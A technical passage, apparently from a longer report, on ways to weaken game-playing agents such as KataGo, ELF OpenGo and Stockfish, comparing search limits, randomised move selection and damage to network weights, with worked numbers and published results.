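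That figure combines very different results for the two colours. With the doubled budget, White won 80–90% of the games, a rating advantage of about 250–400 points, while Black won only 55–75%, an advantage of about 35–200 points that shrank towards zero as the budgets grew. White receives a 7.5-point bonus in Go for moving second, and Tian and colleagues suspect that this bonus seriously handicaps Black. If the bonus adds a fixed number of rating points to White's advantage, it lowers Black's by the same number, so averaging the midpoints of the two ranges cancels it and leaves about 220 points for the extra search.

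Playing a network against itself can also exaggerate the gain, since the side with more simulations searches nearly everything its opponent searches. Tian and colleagues checked this with two different networks and again found a gain of about 200.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gives a second estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, use a rating of 2738 for a 2022 KataGo network at one visit, which means no search. They put a modified version of that network at 5017 with 4,096 visits, 107 points below the original. So the original network at 4,096 visits comes to

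5017 + 107 = 5124

and, since 4,096 is 2¹², the average gain per doubling is

(5124 − 2738) / 12 ≈ 199

This agrees closely with ELF OpenGo, and the agreement doesn't depend on whether 2738 is right. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reached that number through a long chain of comparisons and extrapolations, starting from 20 games that ELF OpenGo won against professionals, so it could be off. But Tseng and colleagues built their higher ratings on it, so any error shifts those ratings by the same amount and cancels when you take the difference.

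The average hides uneven gains from added search, however. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also rates the same KataGo network 325 points above no search with 8 simulations and 1,762 points above no search with 512. The table lists these steps alongside Braun's chess results, counting no search as one simulation.

| Agent | Simulations per move | Elo gained | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
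| KataGo (Go) | 1 to 8 | 325 | 108 |
| KataGo (Go) | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 240 |
| KataGo (Go) | 512 to 4,096 | 624 | 208 |
| Braun (chess) | 1 to 100 | 798 | 120 |
| Braun (chess) | 100 to 1,000 | 469 | 141 |
| Braun (chess) | 1,000 to 10,000 | 189 | 57 |
| Braun (chess) | 10,000 to 100,000 | 137 | 41 |

The third row combines ratings from two separate evaluations, so it is the least reliable of the Go figures. The chess figures have a margin of error of up to about 23 points per doubling, and the two deepest searches ran several simulations at once, which may have weakened them slightly. Even so, the chess agent clearly gains much less from each doubling beyond 1,000 simulations, while KataGo still gains about 200 points at that stage.

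Braun also tested three late versions of his network at two smaller budgets. Their ratings were 2,331 to 2,347 with 64 simulations and 2,658 to 2,714 with 400. The averages are 356 points apart over 2.64 doublings, or about 135 per doubling, which fits the table. However, the networks faced different Stockfish opponents at the two budgets, and the choice of opponent affected Braun's ratings. In a better-controlled test, the opponent stayed the same while the agent's budget rose from 200 to 1,600 simulations. The agent scored 31.8% with 200 simulations, 53.7% with 400 and 74.8% with 1,600. By the Elo formula, the first doubling added 158 points and the next two averaged about 82.

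An operator can't assume that a figure like "200 points per doubling" holds for another agent, or even across one agent's whole range. In Connect4 the gain disappears after about 40 simulations. In Go it is largest between 8 and 512 simulations, the range that someone trying to weaken the agent is likely to use.

The lowest strength that a search limit can reach rises with the quality of the network. At a rating of 2738, KataGo without search plays like a weak professional. On the Go server KGS, a slightly weaker version without search ranked at roughly the level of a top-100 European player, although people play less seriously there than in tournaments. Lc0 with one position per move would be a difficult opponent for a chess master. Fujita's small networks, by contrast, only have to be better than random. Limiting search alone therefore makes KataGo weak enough for hardly any human players.

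If an agent is too strong even with minimal search, one remedy is to use an earlier, weaker network saved during training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* found that curves of strength against simulation count had similar shapes for different KataGo networks and differed mainly in height. A weaker network should therefore lower the agent's strength at every simulation count, including the minimum, and developers can then adjust the count to make finer changes.

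### Why short search weakens an agent unevenly

A shorter search lowers the quality of some moves more than others, and a rating reflects only the average over positions. In many positions, the move the network ranks first is already the best, and the agent plays it with or without a search. Play gets worse in positions where a longer search would have led the agent to choose a different move. Braun compared 600 simulations with 10,000 and found the same preferred move in 72.4% of positions. He also found that extra search helped little where the game was already decided, and most where a few moves were close in quality.

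The standard example in Go is called a ladder (unrelated to the ladder of opponents). One player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it on every move, and the other keeps extending the group to escape. Each move is practically forced. The chase ends at the edge of the board, where the group is captured, or at a stone of the same color along the way, which saves it. A beginner can learn to trace the zigzag with a finger and see which it reaches first.

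Ladders in Go, where one player chases the other's stones across the board, are hard for an AlphaZero-type agent to read. The stone that decides the outcome may be on the far side of the board, so either the network must detect its importance without search or the search must play out the whole sequence. Each simulation adds at most one new position to the tree, so a search of 16 simulations can look at most 16 plies ahead, even if they all follow the same line. If the chase lasts 40 plies, the agent has to rely on the network's estimate of a position partway through.

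Tian and colleagues collected 100 ladder positions and tested ELF OpenGo on them throughout its training. The program beat top professionals 20–0 but never fully mastered these positions. Raising the search budget from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but the program still made mistakes. The researchers suspect that the network memorises particular ladders because its structure is poorly suited to learning the general rule.

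This explains how an agent's rating can decline smoothly as its search budget shrinks, even though its individual failures are abrupt. In any one position, there may be a budget below which the agent chooses the wrong move and above which it chooses the right one. This threshold varies between positions, so average performance over thousands of positions declines gradually. A person playing against the agent encounters these positions one at a time, and might see it play like a professional for 80 moves and then keep extending a group of stones that can't be saved.

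In the KataGo ratings, strength fell more slowly at the lowest simulation counts. Going from 8 simulations to none lowered the rating by 108 points per halving, less than half the drop per halving at higher counts. The ratings therefore don't show the collapse that is sometimes said to happen below some threshold. A collapse is more likely in programs that have no strong policy to choose moves when search is limited, such as MCTS programs without a neural network.

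Shortening the search also causes different failures in different agents. The input to KataGo's network includes a marker for points that may be involved in a ladder. Ordinary code computes this marker before the network runs, so cutting the search doesn't remove it. Finding out what a shorter search has broken therefore requires testing the particular agent.

Predictable gaps are a drawback in a training partner because a person can play the same unchanging agent many times and look for a weakness. One commenter on Meloni's page, a chess player rated about 1750 in the 1980s, remembered a trap that reliably beat the chess computers of that decade but didn't work on those of the 1990s. A learner who finds such a trap gets better at beating the machine, but not necessarily at chess.

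The same commenter nevertheless prefers limiting positions or depth to adding errors to the engine's evaluation, which he says feels bad to play against. He thought Stockfish limited to a depth of 4 looked like an experienced player who sometimes misses complicated tactics. Years earlier, Meloni had tried to make his own engine play like a human by combining a lower speed with a simpler evaluation, but it still seemed too artificial to him. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest that missing complicated tactics is at least a more familiar kind of weakness than blundering at random.

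### What speaks for the method

Limiting search requires setting only one number and no new training. It also reduces the computation the agent needs, whereas adding randomness to the final choice still requires the full search. ELF OpenGo took about 50 seconds to run 80,000 simulations against the professionals, so at the same speed 1,600 would take about one second.

Limiting search is also a convenient way to produce opponents for experiments, because anyone can recreate an opponent from its search limit and a few other settings. Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, trained a language model to play six games. To get opponents of different strengths, they limited MCTS players to between 5 and 1,000 simulations. Before training, the model won 35.24% of its games against the weakest opponent and 5.40%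 against the strongest.

The main advantage of a search cap is that someone other than the agent can enforce it. An operator who controls the computer can stop the search after a set amount of work, without knowing how the agent reasons or trusting it to limit itself. A control inside the agent works only as long as the agent's own code applies it. The advantage of a cap disappears if users can run the network on their own machines.

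The effect of a limit also depends on what the operator counts. A limit on time per move has to exclude any thinking during the opponent's turn. A limit on network calls can allow more search than intended, because many programs store and reuse earlier results. According to KataGo's developer, quoted in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, this typically saves 20% to 50% of the computation in a search. An operator who allows 100 network calls could therefore be allowing 125 to 200 visits. In the steep part of KataGo's curve, the upper figure adds more than 200 Elo points.

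Even a well-enforced search limit can't make the agent weaker than it is with no search. If the agent is already too strong without search, no search budget will weaken it enough.

### Choosing the settings

The number of simulations should double from one test setting to the next, starting at 1 and ending at the agent's normal budget. Evenly spaced settings such as 50, 100, 150 and 200 would have missed the whole rise in Fujita's Connect4 curve. A first pass with few games shows roughly where the rating changes, and most of the remaining games should be played there. Strength can only be adjusted coarsely at the lowest settings, because there is no setting between one simulation and two.

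A plateau is easier to find by comparing settings that are far apart. If doubling the search budget adds 25 Elo points, the larger budget scores about 54% against the smaller one. That is too close to an even match to detect in 100 games, where the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Four such doublings add 100 points and raise the expected score to 64%, a difference that 100 games would normally be enough to detect. If the larger budget still scores about half over several hundred games, the settings between the two can be left out of the range. The comparison should also include opponents that choose their actions differently, since an improvement may show up only against them.

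Every setting should be tested against the same opponents. Braun rated each search budget against two Stockfish opponents, and at 100 simulations the rating from games against the stronger one was 128 points higher. Changing opponents partway through the range of budgets could therefore create a false jump of that size in the ratings or hide a real one.

When one halving of the search lowers the rating far more than the halvings on either side of it, the tester should add settings in between and repeat the matches with fresh games. If the drop remains, the tester should check what the agent can no longer do. A fixed set of tactical positions, like the 100 Go ladders, takes much less time to run than a match, and the share of wrong answers can go on the same graph as the rating. That share may jump at a setting where the rating barely changes. For a training partner, the lowest sensible setting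 is the one just above that jump. If the target rating is lower, a different control has to provide the rest of the reduction.

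## Adding randomness to the choice of move

Adding randomness to the choice of move can make an agent weaker than its network is without search. Even if the network alone is too strong for a beginner, the agent will lose to one if it passes over its best moves often enough.

Sephton, Cowling and Slaven (2015) used move noise in the card game Lords of War. Their agent ran an ordinary MCTS search and then played move a with probability

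P(a) = N(a)^z / Σ N(b)^z

N(a) is the number of simulations that tried move a, the sum runs over all the moves in the position, and z is the strength index. A large z makes the agent play the most visited move nearly every time. At z = 1 it plays moves in proportion to their visits, at z = 0 it chooses every move with equal probability, and below zero it favours the moves the search visited least. Sephton and colleagues tested values from 1 to 6. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *On Strength Adjustment for MCTS-Based Programs* that this range covered only about 100 Elo points.

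Lower values of z would widen the range, but they would also allow very bad moves. MCTS gives a few simulations to poor moves to explore them, and at z = 0 a move with one visit is as likely to be chosen as a move with 500. Sephton and colleagues suggested drawing only from a fixed number of top moves. Wu and colleagues object that this doesn't help when every candidate but one is a blunder.

### Filtering out rarely visited moves

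Wu and colleagues instead drop every move with fewer than a fraction R of the most-visited move's visits, so the number of candidates depends on the position. If the search put nearly all its simulations into one move, the agent has to play that move.

Suppose a search ends with 500, 200, 60 and 10 visits on four moves, and R = 0.1. The threshold is 50 visits, so the fourth move drops out. At z = 2 the other three have weights of 250,000, 40,000 and 3,600. Dividing each weight by their total, 293,600, gives the probabilities. The last column shows z = −1 without the filter.

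| Visits | z = 2 | z = 0 | z = −1 | z = −1, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 85.1% | 33.3% | 8.5% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 13.6% | 33.3% | 21.1% | 4.0% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 33.3% | 70.4% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.9% |

At z = 2 the filter makes almost no difference, because the fourth move would have had a probability of only 0.03%. It matters much more at z = −1, where without it the agent would have an 80% chance of playing a move that the search had barely explored.

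### The test on ELF OpenGo

Wu and colleagues tried the method on ELF OpenGo with one second per move and R = 0.1. They played 250 games at each setting against the version with z = 0, because the full-strength program would have beaten the weakest versions too easily to give useful ratings. These are some of their results, with ratings relative to full strength:

| z | Score against z = 0 | Elo rating |
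|---|---|---|
| Always the most visited move | 97.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 94.4% | −153 |
| 1 | 91.2% | −237 |
| 0.5 | 71.6% | −483 |
| 0 | 50% | −644 |
| −1 | 21.6% | −868 |
| −2 | 12.4% | −983 |
| Always the least visited candidate | 7.2% | −1,088 |

Going from z = 2 to z = −2 lowered the rating by 830 points. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the nine settings they tested in that range and reported an error of 48 Elo points. Repeating the fit on their published ratings gives a slope of about 238 points per unit of z and shows that 48 points is the average gap between the line and the ratings. The largest gap is 114 points, at z = 1. The rating also changes less evenly than a straight line suggests. Going from z = 2 to z = 1 lowered it by only 84 points, while going from z = 1 to z = 0.5 lowered it by 246. Some of this unevenness is surely due to chance, because the intervals around these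 ratings extend about 45 to 130 points on either side.

An S-shaped curve fits better, with an error of 26 points. This makes sense because the rating has to level off at both ends, where the agent always plays the most visited move or always the least visited candidate.

The 830-point range is less certain than the close fit suggests. Both ends of the range come from lopsided matches, and combining their errors gives an interval of roughly 730 to 985 points. Every rating also comes from games against a single opponent, another version of the same program. Testing against a variety of opponents might give a different range.

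The filter also limits how weak the program can become. With R = 0.1, the weakest possible version was 1,088 points below full strength, which still leaves a program like ELF OpenGo very strong. To cover beginner levels, Wu and colleagues also applied the method to three versions of another Go program, CGI. They estimate that ELF OpenGo covers ratings from 3300 to 4300 and the three versions of CGI cover 2600 to 3700, 1800 to 2800 and 900 to 2000. The ranges overlap, so an operator can set the rough level by choosing the program and the exact level by choosing z. Wu and colleagues tested the two weaker programs against amateurs on a Go server and the two stronger ones against professionals.

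### Setting the threshold

If R is too high, z has little effect because few moves pass the filter. An average of only 1.9 moves passed at R = 0.25 and 1.4 at R = 0.5, so in many positions the agent had no choice to make. Wu and colleagues found that the range of strength shrank to less than 500 points at high thresholds, and that changing z made no significant difference at the highest threshold.

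If R is too low, the rating drops quickly as z falls and then stops changing, which leaves only a narrow range of z for tuning strength. In these games, the most visited move received about 259 visits on average, so a threshold of R = 0.02 allowed moves with as few as five or six visits, many of which the search had tried only to explore. Wu and colleagues recommend 0.05 or 0.1. At 0.1, a move typically needed about 26 visits to qualify.

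These numbers depend on the size of the search. With 50 simulations in total, a threshold of 0.1 could admit a move with four visits.

### How bad can a chosen move be?

Wu and colleagues argue that the filter limits how bad a chosen move can be, whatever the value of z. Their argument treats the candidate moves as players in the Bradley–Terry model, each with a strength λ, and assumes that in any one position

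λ(a) = k · N(a)^c

The constant k can differ between positions, but the exponent c can't. Dividing the strength of a move by that of the most visited move cancels k, and converting the result to Elo gives the gap between them:

gap = 400 · c · log₁₀(N(a) / N(top))

Every candidate has at least R times the top count, so no candidate can be more than 400 · c · log₁₀(1/R) points worse than the top move. Negative values of z make the agent choose moves near this limit more often, but they don't change the limit.

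The guarantee is loose, though. Wu and colleagues estimated c at about 6.2 from their games with R = 0.1, which puts the limit at roughly 2,500 Elo points below the top move. An agent that always played moves at that limit would be a beginner compared with ELF OpenGo. The weakest version they measured lost only 1,088 points, because many positions have only one candidate move or a least visited candidate well above the threshold.

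To check the assumption, Wu and colleagues used the visit counts from about 2,000 games to predict how strength should vary with z. The prediction missed the measured ratings by about 40 points. This supports the shape of the curve reasonably well, although they had scaled the predicted curve to match the measured ratings at the two extremes. But the check only covers averages over whole games, which can be accurate even if some moves are far worse than the formula allows. The estimates of c also varied from 3.3 to 6.2 depending on the threshold, although they should all have been the same. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower values to noise from barely visited moves when R is small and to a lack of candidates when R is large.

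The assumption fails when visits don't reflect a move's quality. Suppose the policy strongly favours a move that loses a large group of stones, and the search spends 40 simulations on it before finding the refutation. If the best move ends with 300 visits, the losing move has 13% of the top count and passes the filter at R = 0.1. The agent may still play it, even though the search has refuted it. The move's average value Q would reveal the problem, but the filter uses only visit counts.

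### Noise and search length in 2048

In the puzzle game 2048, a single player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid to merge equal ones, and new tiles appear at random. Guei (2023), in *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048*, applied the same draw and filter to an MCTS agent for this game and played 1,000 games at each setting. There is no opponent, so strength is the average score. With R = 0.25 the results, in thousands of points, were as follows:

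| Simulations per move | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 | z = 5 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 325 | 383 | 423 | 472 | 488 |
| 1,000 | 491 | 510 | 520 | 527 | 539 |
| 4,400 | 538 | 544 | 549 | 549 | 553 |

With 140 simulations, lowering z to 0 reduced the agent's score by a third. The score fell well below the 423,000 points that the same agent averaged with a single simulation, so randomness in the choice of move weakened the agent more than cutting its search to the minimum did. With 4,400 simulations, the same change reduced the score by about 3%.

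A likely reason is that a longer search concentrates its visits on fewer moves. 2048 has at most four moves per turn, and if only one passes the filter, z has no effect. Any others that pass may be nearly as good. Whatever the reason, a value of z calibrated at one search budget can't be used at another. The operator should fix the budget, then R, and then measure the rating at different values of z.

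### Stockfish's Skill Level

Stockfish has no visit counts, so it adds its randomness to the scores of its moves. Skill Level 20 is full strength. At any lower level, Stockfish's 2025 source code chooses a move in four steps:

1. Search at least four candidate lines instead of one, or all the legal moves if there are fewer than four.
2. Search to depth 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, as at full strength.
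3. After finishing depth 1 + level (with the level rounded down), add a "push" to each candidate's score and pick the candidate with the highest total.
4. Keep searching until the time runs out, then play the move picked in step 3.

If the search ends before reaching that depth, the engine makes its pick from the scores it has by then. The push is

push = (w · (top − score) + Δ · r) / 128

Here w is the weakness, equal to 120 − 2 · level, and top is the score of the best candidate. Δ is the score gap between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn. The engine draws a new random whole number r from 0 to w − 1 for each candidate.

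The fixed part of the push makes up most of a worse move's deficit. At level 5, for example, w is 110, so each candidate gets back 110/128, or 86%, of the gap between its score and the top score. The random part then easily reorders what is left. Take four invented candidates that lie within a pawn of each other, with scores of 50, 40, 20 and −10 in the engine's units. Δ is 60. If the random numbers come out as 20, 75, 90 and 30, the totals are:

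| Candidate | Score | Fixed part | Random part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | 9.4 | 59.4 |
| B | 40 | 8.6 | 35.2 | 83.8 |
| C | 20 | 25.8 | 42.2 | 88.0 |
| D | −10 | 51.6 | 14.1 | 55.7 |

The engine plays C (it also rounds the pushes, which changes nothing here). Over many draws from the same four scores, it would choose each candidate about this often:

| Candidate | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 19 |
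|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | 33% | 49% |
| B | 27% | 30% | 34% |
| C | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| D | 20% | 14% | 2% |

At level 20 the engine always plays its first choice in this position, but even at level 19 it does so only half the time. This fits a small test in *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty* (chesskobra, 2023), where Stockfish's strength dropped drastically from level 20 to 19 while levels 19, 18 and 17 stayed close together. Searching four lines also weakens the engine somewhat by itself. According to Stockfish's guide, the best move found is weaker because the engine spends part of its effort on the other lines.

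Stockfish's Skill Level setting both limits the search depth used to choose a move and makes the engine play a weaker move now and then. According to the code, the engine still searches to its usual depth, but below level 20 it generally discards what it finds after depth 1 + level. At level 0 it plays from a search one ply deep, plus any extra moves it examines to settle exchanges. A common description of Skill Level wrongly says that it leaves the search depth untouched. Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* encourages this reading, since it mentions the extra lines and the probability of a weaker move but not the depth.

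Level 5 picks its move at depth 6, which a modern computer reaches almost instantly, so it should play about equally well with a tenth of a second or ten minutes. Its rating in tests can still change with the time control, because opponents that use the extra time get stronger. As a cap, Skill Level has the same weakness as noise on visit counts, because Stockfish prints its best line during the search.

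### From a target rating to a level

UCI_Elo, the option that accepts a target rating, runs on the same mechanism. Joost VandeVondele added it in July 2019, and his note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) explains that the engine converts the requested rating to a fractional Skill Level. In Stockfish's 2026 code the conversion starts by placing the rating R on a scale from 0 to 1:

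e = (R − 1320) / (3190 − 1320)

It then calculates

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.311438

and limits the result to between 0 and 19. For a rating of 2000, e is 680/1870, or 0.3636. The four terms are 1.79, −5.40, 8.11 and −0.31, which add up to a level of about 4.2. The engine therefore picks its move at depth 5 with a weakness of 111.6. Other ratings give:

| UCI_Elo | Level | Depth of the pick | Weakness w |
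|---|---|---|---|
| 1320 | 0 | 1 | 120 |
| 2000 | 4.2 | 5 | 111.6 |
| 2200 | 5.0 | 6 | 110.0 |
| 2600 | 7.8 | 8 | 104.5 |
| 3190 | 18.4 | 19 | 83.2 |

Between 1320 and 2600, the depth rises from 1 ply to 8, but the weakness falls by only 13%. In the invented position above, going from level 0 to level 5 raised the chance of playing the best move only from 29% to 33%. Most of the difference in strength between the lower settings therefore probably comes from depth, which makes Stockfish's Skill Level at least as much a search limit as a form of move noise.

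The depth is a whole number, so it jumps by one ply whenever the level passes an integer, while the weakness changes smoothly. Two ratings just either side of such a jump may differ more in strength than two others the same distance apart. (The labels have larger errors than this, as the matches between settings showed.)

### Strong play with sudden blunders

Players' main complaint about added randomness is that the agent plays well for a long time and then does something absurd. One player, chesskobra, was looking for engines rated 1800 to 2200, but not ones that play strongly most of the time "and then randomly hang pieces" (leave them to be captured for nothing).

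In Stockfish's formula, the random part of the push can be worth almost a pawn, and the fixed part offsets most of a move's deficit, so the engine can choose a move that its own search scores much lower than the best. The chosen move can score at most (w − 1)/(128 − w) pawns below the best. This limit is nearly 15 pawns at level 0, about 6 at level 5 and 1.8 at level 19. Suppose that only one move saves a knight and the three other candidates each lose three pawns' worth. At level 5, which corresponds to a UCI_Elo of 2200, the engine would play one of the losing moves about 27% of the time. At level 0, if the alternatives each lost nine pawns' worth, or about a queen, it would play one of them 18% of the time.

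The same engine looks competent in quiet positions because it chooses only among its four best moves, which may all be reasonable. In a sharp position, only the first of the four may be any good, so the engine can easily choose a bad move. Wu and colleagues found this fault in drawing from a fixed number of top moves. Their filter reduces it because a forced move usually collects nearly all the visits.

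The filter doesn't remove all blunders, because small probabilities add up over a game. In the worked example with z = 2, the 60-visit move had a probability of 1.2%. If the agent faced a similar choice on each of 100 moves, it would play such a move at least once in about 71% of games. The blunder would be as likely in an easy position as in a hard one.

KaTrain is a program for playing and reviewing Go games with KataGo. In the forum post *Developing weak AIs in KaTrain*, its developer, sanderl (2020), described several weakened bots that had played around 6,000 games online in three weeks. One of them picks a random subset of the legal moves and plays the one with the highest policy value. With his example settings, the subset on an empty board has about 124 of the 361 points, so the best move is missing about two times in three. If the best move overall has a policy value above 0.95,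 the bot plays it even when it isn't in the subset. Even so, the best move in the subset was very bad often enough that the bot's play looked strange.

His favourite bot raises each move's policy probability to a power and picks randomly from the moves above a small threshold. This is Wu and colleagues' method with policy in place of visit counts, so it needs no search. An amateur who tried the bot found its play natural for about 150 moves. After that, it made strange moves when it was behind and missed immediate threats near the end.

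A third bot makes a move less likely the more points it loses, with a probability proportional to e^(−s · points lost), where s sets the strength. At s = 0.5, a move that loses one point is 61% as likely as the best move, and one that loses ten points is less than 1% as likely. The bot therefore rarely makes disastrous moves, but it is weak in the endgame, where losing a single point is a serious mistake. sanderl also notes that two mistakes can cost the same number of points and look completely different to a person. Misreading whether a group in the corner can survive is a normal human error, while ignoring a direct threat to capture 20 stones is not. Any formula based only on points gives two such moves the same probability, which is one reason to train a model on human games instead.

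### Going below the lowest level

Stockfish's official settings go no lower than a rating of about 1320, which is too strong for many beginners. One user in the Lichess forum thread *Any beginner level uci chess engine?* wanted to go down to 800 but found that the engine didn't accept any value below 1320. The limit comes only from the formula, and a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*, written when the minimum was slightly higher, explains that it is the rating that Skill Level 0 achieves.

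The chess site Lichess goes lower by using Fairy-Stockfish, a modified version that accepts levels from −20 to 20. *How strong are the stockfish levels?*, another thread on the site's forum, lists the settings behind its eight difficulty levels:

| Lichess level | Skill Level | Maximum depth | Estimated rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | 5 | under 400 |
| 2 | −5 | 5 | 500 |
| 3 | −1 | 5 | 800 |
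| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1100 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 1500 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 | 1900 |
| 7 | 15 | 13 | 2300 |
| 8 | full strength | 22 | 2800+ |

The person who posted the ratings admits to having more or less made up the first three.

At level −4, the weakness reaches 128, so the fixed part of the push cancels a bad move's deficit and the choice is random. Below −4, the fixed part is larger than the deficit, so the worst of the four candidates has the highest total before the random part is added. If Fairy-Stockfish uses the official formula unchanged, Lichess levels 1 and 2 favor the worse of their candidate moves.

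That would explain a game described by Blass in *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?* The engine could have given checkmate in one move with its rook, but it moved the rook to a different square and went on to lose to a beginner. Blass took this for a random move and asked how often such moves occur. But chess engines score a forced mate far above any gain of material. With a Skill Level of −5, a candidate move that didn't mate would get back its whole deficit plus another 1.6% of it. Because the deficit is so large, that extra 1.6% would outweigh the random part, and the engine would pass up the mate whenever it had a candidate that didn't mate. Another poster in the thread had seen the engine decline to capture a free queen at low settings, which fits the same pattern.

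### Crashes in strength-limited endgames

A strength control is also extra code that can fail, and tests of the full-strength program may never run it. In July 2026 Miloslav Macůrek fixed a bug that made Stockfish crash or play an illegal move in some endgames, but only when a strength limit was on. His explanation appears in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026).

The code for the push assumed that the first candidate always had the highest score. When the engine uses tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for positions with few pieces, Stockfish orders the moves by their tablebase rank, so the first candidate may not have the highest score and the gap Δ could be negative. The program multiplied Δ by a random number of a type that can't hold negative values, so the result wrapped round to a huge number and overflowed. No candidate then passed the test for the highest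 total, and the engine had no move to play.

Macůrek reproduced the crash within a few moves by setting UCI_Elo to 2900 in an endgame with a king, bishop and knight against a lone king. His fix calculates the gap between the candidates' highest and lowest scores, whatever their order. Stockfish's standard benchmark gave the same result before and after the fix because it never runs the strength-limiting code. Developers who offer a weakened agent therefore need to test the weakened version itself, including in endgames with tablebases switched on.

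## Damaging the network's parameters or units

Shortening the search or randomising the final move leaves the trained network intact. Damaging the network can weaken an agent that is still too strong even with almost no search. This takes a few lines of code and no training, but it is much harder to predict how strong the agent will be afterwards and which skills it will lose.

### Four kinds of damage

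A network consists of units and weights. Each unit combines several inputs into one output, and the weights are the trained numbers that determine how much each input counts.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units. Developers normally use it only during training, to keep a network from relying too heavily on its training examples, but they can leave it on during play. With dropout probability p, a unit's output h becomes

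h′ = m · h / (1 − p)

where m is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Most implementations divide by 1 − p so that the average output stays the same. At p = 0.95, only about one unit in twenty still works, and its output is 20 times as large.

Weight noise adds a small random number to every weight. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, write it as

θ′ = θ + σ · ε

Here θ stands for all the weights, ε for independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ for the size of the noise.

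Pruning sets some weights to zero. In the simplest version, a weight w survives only if it is far enough from zero:

ŵ = w if |w| > τ, and 0 otherwise

Raising the threshold τ removes more weights.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which means rounding it to one of a few allowed values. With N bits there are 2^N values, and if they are evenly spaced, the step between them is

S = (w_max − w_min) / (2^N − 1)

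If the weights run from −0.7 to 0.8, four bits give steps of 0.1, so rounding changes a weight by at most 0.05. Two bits give steps of 0.5 and changes of up to 0.25. (Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, print 2^(N−1) − 1 in the denominator, which would leave half of the values unused.)

### Damage that changes and damage that stays

Dropout normally picks new units to switch off every time the network runs. Noise, pruning and quantisation are usually applied once, before the first game, and the agent then keeps the same damaged network. This difference matters in a tree search, which runs the network many times and averages the values.

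Suppose the damage typically shifts a value estimate by 0.4, on a scale from −1 to +1. If every shift is independent, the average over 100 simulations is typically off by 0.4/√100, or 0.04. But if fixed damage makes the network misjudge every position after a certain move by the same 0.4, the average for that move stays off by 0.4 however long the search runs. Real fixed damage falls between these two cases. Its errors vary from position to position and partly cancel, but any error the positions share remains.

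The search uses a single draw of the policy for each position instead of averaging it in the same way, so one unlucky draw at the current position can misdirect the whole search for that move. A longer search offsets this error too, because the policy then counts for less.

An agent whose damage is redrawn between games may judge the same position differently in the next game. An agent with fixed damage is more consistent, but it has permanent blind spots that a person who plays against it regularly can learn to exploit.

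### Dropout in AlphaZero

Before building the version of AlphaDDA that varies dropout during a game, Fujita tested AlphaZero with dropout held constant. AlphaZero's network has a body, which processes the position, and two heads, which turn the result into a policy and a value. He applied dropout only to the heads' fully connected layers, where each unit receives every output of the previous layer.

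He rated each setting on his five-rung ladder, with 50 games per rung, for Connect4 and for Othello on both board sizes. The agent's rating fell as the dropout probability rose, but even at 0.95, the highest setting he allowed, the agent was stronger than the random player.

This floor exists partly because the search still works when the network's outputs are nearly meaningless. The search gets the legal moves from the game's rules, and when a simulation reaches the end of a game, it uses the real result instead of the network's estimate. In Connect4, a player has at most seven moves, so at most 7 + 49 = 56 positions lie within the next two plies. A search of 200 simulations can examine them all if it spreads its effort fairly evenly. It will then find any immediate winning move and detect any threat by the opponent to win on the next turn. A random player with seven open columns, only one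 of which wins, picks the winning column one time in seven.

This explains the floor less well in Othello, because games usually end with the board nearly full, so for most of the game a search of a few hundred simulations won't reach a finished position. The intact body, the surviving units in the heads and the averaging out of redrawn errors probably matter more there. Fujita's test can't separate these causes. Drawing the dropout once per game and allowing only one simulation per move would remove most of the benefit of search and show how much of the floor remains.

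### Weight noise in small game networks

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) measured the effect of weight noise on small networks that play puzzle games on a coloured grid. Each network has 57,289 weights and chooses its actions without search. Language models wrote the weights directly from the games' source code, without training. Lehmann scaled the noise to the typical size of the weights in each part of the network and measured how often the networks solved levels that the language models hadn't seen.

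Across 18 networks for six games, average success fell from 51% to 31% when the noise was only a ten-millionth of the typical weight. At a ten-thousandth, it was 5%. Lehmann then asked the language models for weights that could tolerate noise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol managed it:

| Relative noise | Astra, ordinary | Astra, noise-resistant | Sol, ordinary | Sol, noise-resistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
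| None | 63% | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 35% | 59% | 26% | 48% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 24% | 59% | 14% | 48% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 59% | 3% | 48% |
| 10⁻³ | 5% | 53% | 3% | 41% |
| 10⁻² | 3% | 10% | 1% | 4% |

The noise-resistant networks tolerate about 10,000 times as much noise as the ordinary ones, although both kinds have the same structure and similar success without noise. A noise setting that suits one network may therefore do nothing to another, or destroy it. The noise-resistant networks are also hard to set to an intermediate strength, because nearly all of their decline happens as the noise increases from 10⁻³ to 10⁻².

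An average can also make the decline look smoother than it is for any one network. Lehmann tested another 18 networks whose structure the language models had designed. Five of them lost more than half their success at 10⁻⁷, while five others kept theirs up to 10⁻⁴.

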